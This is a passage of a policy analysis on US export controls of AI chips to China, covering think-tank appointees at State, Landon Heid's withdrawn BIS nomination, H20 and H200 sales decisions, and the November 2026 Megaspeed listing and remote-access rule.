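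Heritage and American Compass can both support a ban on selling AI chips to China, but they disagree about how to get chips made in America. Heritage Action opposed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, while American Compass supports public money for such industries. Needham had opposed government support for business in 2014 and 2015, when he led Heritage Action and it campaigned to close the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods.

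American Compass and Ward support similar restrictions for different reasons. Ward wants to weaken an adversary and is content for factories to move to friendly countries. American Compass wants more of the factories in the United States, which can mean tariffs on friendly countries too. Trump's trade policy has been closer to American Compass's position.

### Michael Anton and the argument over Taiwan

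From early 2025, Anton ran the Policy Planning Staff, the office Ward joined. He had worked on communications for the NSC in Trump's first term. Semafor's *MAGA intellectual Darren Beattie will fill key State Department role* identifies Anton as the writer of "The Flight 93 Election", which argued for electing Trump in 2016 whatever the risks. Semafor saw such appointments as Rubio's way of reassuring Trump's most committed supporters.

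In 2021 Anton argued in "Why It's Clearly Not In America's Interest To Go To War Over Taiwan" that defending the island was not worth the risk of nuclear war, according to The Wire China's summary. Ward, who takes nearly the opposite view of the stakes, calls Taiwan the "lock" on the Pacific and says its fall would permanently shift the military balance in Asia.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Ward wants to deter an attack so that nobody has to fight, while Anton asks what to do if deterrence fails. But deterrence works only if Beijing thinks the United States might fight, and Anton had said in print that it should not. Their disagreement also matters for AI because TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip maker, makes Nvidia's most advanced processors.

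Needham's complaints about forced labour and TikTok don't show whether he would support fighting over Taiwan. Someone can want Americans to stop buying from China and still refuse to fight over Taiwan, as many of Trump's supporters do, so the label "China hawk" is a poor guide to what an appointee would advise in a military crisis.

### Their time in office

Needham became Rubio's counselor and chief of staff on 20 January 2025 and replaced Anton as director of policy planning on 15 September, according to *Michael Needham (political advisor)*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. Needham had long criticised China's trade practices, while Anton was known for opposing a war over Taiwan. There is no sign that the change hardened policy on technology, and within three months Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China.

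In April 2026 Needham attended peace talks between Israel and Lebanon at the State Department. Axios reported his promotion to the White House on 26 May, and he was still deputy national security adviser on 4 December 2026. His role, if any, in decisions on AI chips is unclear, but he is better placed to influence them now than he was as counselor.

His successor as counselor, Dan Holler, had spent 13 years at Heritage and Heritage Action. Caputo's account of Holler's work covers Israel, Lebanon, Cuba and Venezuela but not China, so a Heritage background did not necessarily lead to a China job. Holler plans to leave early in 2027. ABC News' *Top Rubio aide becomes the latest senior official to leave* (2026) calls his the seventh high-level departure from the department since mid-October. Jeremy Lewin, also among those departures, lost his job as head of policy planning shortly before the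 November elections after colleagues accused him of overstepping his role.

Ward has been much less visible. Public sources don't show what he did at the State Department, on AI or anything else, or whether he still works there. Hudson lists him as a former fellow, so he has not gone back to his old job, unlike Harding, who returned to Heritage. The lack of public information is weak evidence of how much influence he had, since most of the Policy Planning Staff's advice stays internal.

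Nathan Levine, a China analyst who writes as N.S. Lyons, also joined the department in mid-2025, in what UnHerd described as a senior policy role. He had been a visiting fellow at Heritage and published a long paper there in June 2024 called "China and the Global Culture War", according to The Heritage Foundation's *Nathan Levine*, so he at least partly fits the group. But his concerns went beyond China. He said he joined because he thought the next few years were the last chance to save the United States and the West from a "totalitarian future".

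## The Bureau of Industry and Security: Landon Heid's failed nomination and the chip decisions

The two people Trump chose to run export controls did not come from think tanks. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, is a trade lawyer. Landon Heid, Trump's choice for a post under Kessler, came from the staff of the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Heid was the hawk of the two, but he never took office at BIS. In the 19 months after his Senate hearing, the administration loosened the limits on AI chips that he had wanted to tighten, then partly changed course in November 2026.

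### Heid's nomination

Trump selected Heid in February 2025 as assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, the official who oversees export controls for national security. In *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 10 April that he had been a diplomat for five years and had worked at the embassy in Beijing during the first year of the pandemic. He called China's pursuit of AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced chips a profound threat, and said whichever country dominates these technologies will shape the world's economic order.

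He was more specific in his written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In the committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), he said the United States had been too slow to respond to new technology and Chinese evasion, and that BIS should update its controls often. He promised to keep China from getting advanced American AI technology "either through direct imports or remotely", meaning by renting chips over the internet. BIS did not issue a rule against such rentals until November 2026.

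Heid also accepted that officials setting controls should consider whether China could buy a product elsewhere or make it itself, the test chip companies usually invoke. But he would drop a unilateral American control only where the foreign product was better and the control did almost no good, which would not describe Nvidia's chips. He did not say how powerful a chip must be before BIS should refuse to license it. He also would not commit to putting CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List, promising only "intense scrutiny" of such firms.

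Warren asked Heid whether he would ever relax controls on a technology like semiconductors at Xi Jinping's request, and he answered only "No". He was less firm about Russia, saying that BIS should follow the president's foreign policy. When the committee approved him on 6 May by 13 votes to 11, along party lines, Warren criticised him for refusing to rule out lifting controls on Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*.

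The full Senate never voted on Heid, and Trump withdrew the nomination in September 2025. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Heid was by then working at the NSC. Neither he nor the White House explained the withdrawal. Chris McGuire, the former NSC technology official, called it "very concerning" and feared that the administration would further weaken the limits on chip sales. The timing only modestly supports that reading, because Trump had already reversed the ban on H20 sales in July, while Heid was still his nominee, and Heid had a White House job when he lost the nomination. Still, BIS lost the one senior nominee who had promised in writing to tighten the rules on AI.

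### The 50% rule

Heid's most concrete proposal at his hearing was that BIS stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, such as a Malaysian branch. He was responding to Senator Jim Banks, who was worried that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Heid wanted BIS to copy the 50% rule that the Treasury's sanctions office has long had. He called this "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List*.

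Commerce announced its version on 29 September 2025, effective that day. Bryan Burack of Heritage praised the rule as a national security victory in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site that Heritage founded. BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary, but exporters had to find out who owned their customers. A listed company could still get around the rule by holding 49% of a buyer or using an independent middleman.

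The rule was in force for about six weeks. China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October, and the United States suspended the 50% rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Hawks saw this as the danger of treating export controls as something to trade. Defenders of the truce could answer that American factories needed the rare earths at once, while the rule's benefits would have taken years to appear. Both points are fair, but the episode also gave Chinese leaders reason to think that retaliation works.

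### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under American export limits. After the Biden administration blocked exports of its A100 and H100 to China in 2022, the company made weaker versions for that market, the A800 and H800, which Commerce banned the next year. Nvidia then made the H20. The Trump administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, and its competitor AMD sell the comparable MI308, in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

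The payment itself also troubled hawks. If a sale endangers national security, giving the Treasury a 15% share does not make the sale safer, and the share gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

Some officials doubted that the deals reflected any strategy. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom blamed cuts to the NSC and the departure of specialists from Commerce. One compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Meanwhile, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying Trump directly. The NSC's senior technology official was among those dismissed in April 2025, the month the administration restricted the H20, so he was not there to argue against reversing the restriction.

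The disorder sometimes worked against China. By September 2025 BIS had nearly stopped approving licences, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting, and some of the delays kept chips and tools from Chinese companies. On 29 August the administration also tightened one set of rules, requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences before shipping chip-making equipment to their own plants in China.

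In December 2025 Trump went further and decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200, this time in exchange for a 25% tariff. Feith was among the hawks who opposed the decision. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but in January 2026 it published a rule that it would consider applications case by case if the applicant met extra security requirements.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to publish the chip licensing records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent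 and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, with more memory. By the estimate Feith cited, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. Legal sales would have added more computing power than that if the companies had delivered every approved chip. The approvals are good evidence of what BIS was willing to permit, but the companies did not deliver all the chips. Nvidia said that it had made only "limited shipments" and had stopped, despite holding approvals. BIS said that the records showed its openness with Congress and that the January rule had imposed significant new security conditions.

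In January 2026 the administration also pushed out two key officials in the BIS office that deals with foreign technology inside the United States. Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, called this part of a wider weakening of the agencies that protect American technology supply chains. The office has no role in chip exports, but it can ban whole classes of products from countries such as China and Russia. It had used that power twice, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese and Russian connected cars in January 2025, and its next priorities had included cloud computing and robotics. The removals suggest that the administration's softer line extended beyond exports.

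### Do chip sales speed China up or keep it dependent?

Hawks argue that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Liza Tobin, who was a China director at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the H20 deal eased China's "biggest constraint in the AI race". She argued that China wants to make its own advanced chips but cannot yet do so well enough, and that American sales fill the gap until it can. On this view, the sales do not discourage Chinese chip making, and China's chip makers catch up while its AI companies use Nvidia's chips.

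Huang argued the opposite and, according to Axios, largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If Chinese companies could buy a good American chip that is a step behind the best, they would have less reason to buy from Huawei, which would then earn less to spend on better chips. China would stay dependent on American technology, which Washington could later threaten to withhold. Nvidia also has a financial interest in these sales, having earned 21% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 13% in 2024.

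The argument from dependence works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips and Washington is willing to cut off supply. Beijing has been trying to reduce its companies' reliance on those chips. Lutnick opposed blacklisting even one Singapore company in November 2026 because he feared a trade war, so he seems unlikely to use the much bigger threat of a cutoff.

The hawks' difficulty is enforcing export controls. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, companies kept supplying it by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration extended the controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Controls can work after such gaps are closed, but closing them requires specialists, and BIS had been losing them. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when it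 imposed the 2022 controls, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

How much the chip decisions matter depends on how AI develops. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds trace the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many hawks believe that if models can soon build their successors without human help, a lead of even a few months could become decisive, so the United States should use its advantage in chips now. Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress, in which case briefly delaying China achieves little and the lost sales outweigh the benefit.

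Goujon and Reynolds also estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. They compared making deals, in which China rents chips through large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement that also cancels the H200 licences. The estimates depend heavily on how fast China increases its own chip production.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
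|---|---|---|
| Making deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the larger American lead in both columns. But critics say the controls themselves would make Chinese production grow quickly. If they are entirely right, strict controls with fast Chinese growth should be compared with deals and slow growth. On Rhodium Group's figures, the American lead in 2030 would then be five times either way, while strict controls would double the 2027 lead from six times to twelve. That favours the hawks, at least for this decade, but the figures count only computing power and leave out lost revenue and the harm China could do by withholding rare earths again.

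### Megaspeed and the rules of November 2026

The best-documented case of delay in adding companies to the Entity List is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced Nvidia chips to provide computing power to Chinese firms over the internet. American officials also suspected it of illegally diverting chips to China. According to Axios, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his top advisers since autumn 2025 to act against the company, and other officials repeatedly warned Kessler about it in meetings of deputy secretaries.

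Marco Rubio, as secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw a classified memo on Megaspeed and an employee of the company whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Lutnick received the memo in May 2026, before a trip to China. On 11 November, Axios, citing six unnamed senior sources, reported that Trump had approved action on suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted.

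The sources described 5 November in the most detail, two days after Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. In the White House Situation Room, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent. The group then went to Trump, who phoned Elon Musk for advice. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, but Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, the sources said, Lutnick proposed to come back with options instead.

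A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Two days after the report, Bessent told CNBC that four departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). His statement put the delay on the record, but the story of Trump's three approvals still rests on unnamed sources. State and Defense vote on listings, but BIS drafts and publishes them, which let Commerce hold out against a majority of the cabinet members involved.

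Three Republican House committee chairmen asked Kessler, Huang and Nvidia's general counsel to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The New York Times had reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened.

The administration then made its biggest change to the chip rules since Trump returned to office. BIS announced the new rule on 15 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and filed it the next day. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies rarely credit their own rules to others, and the wording suggests Commerce wanted some distance from this one.

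The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. This addresses the rental gap Feith raised with the Senate in June. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because buyers there might pass the chips on, though many American-owned operations are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls on advanced chips.

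Commerce still handles enforcement. The NSC and the Treasury could write the rule over Lutnick's objections, but they cannot process the licences. Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. He had fought to list Megaspeed because he objected to Chinese firms evading the rules, but he did not object to licensed sales of the H200. Many hawks want those sales stopped as well.

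Three days later Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. It named Megaspeed's Thai affiliate separately, the kind of step that Heid's 50% rule was meant to make unnecessary.

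The dispute with Congress continued after the listing. International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026) reports that on 3 December Mast accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get round the export restrictions, and that the department denied it. Mast will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.
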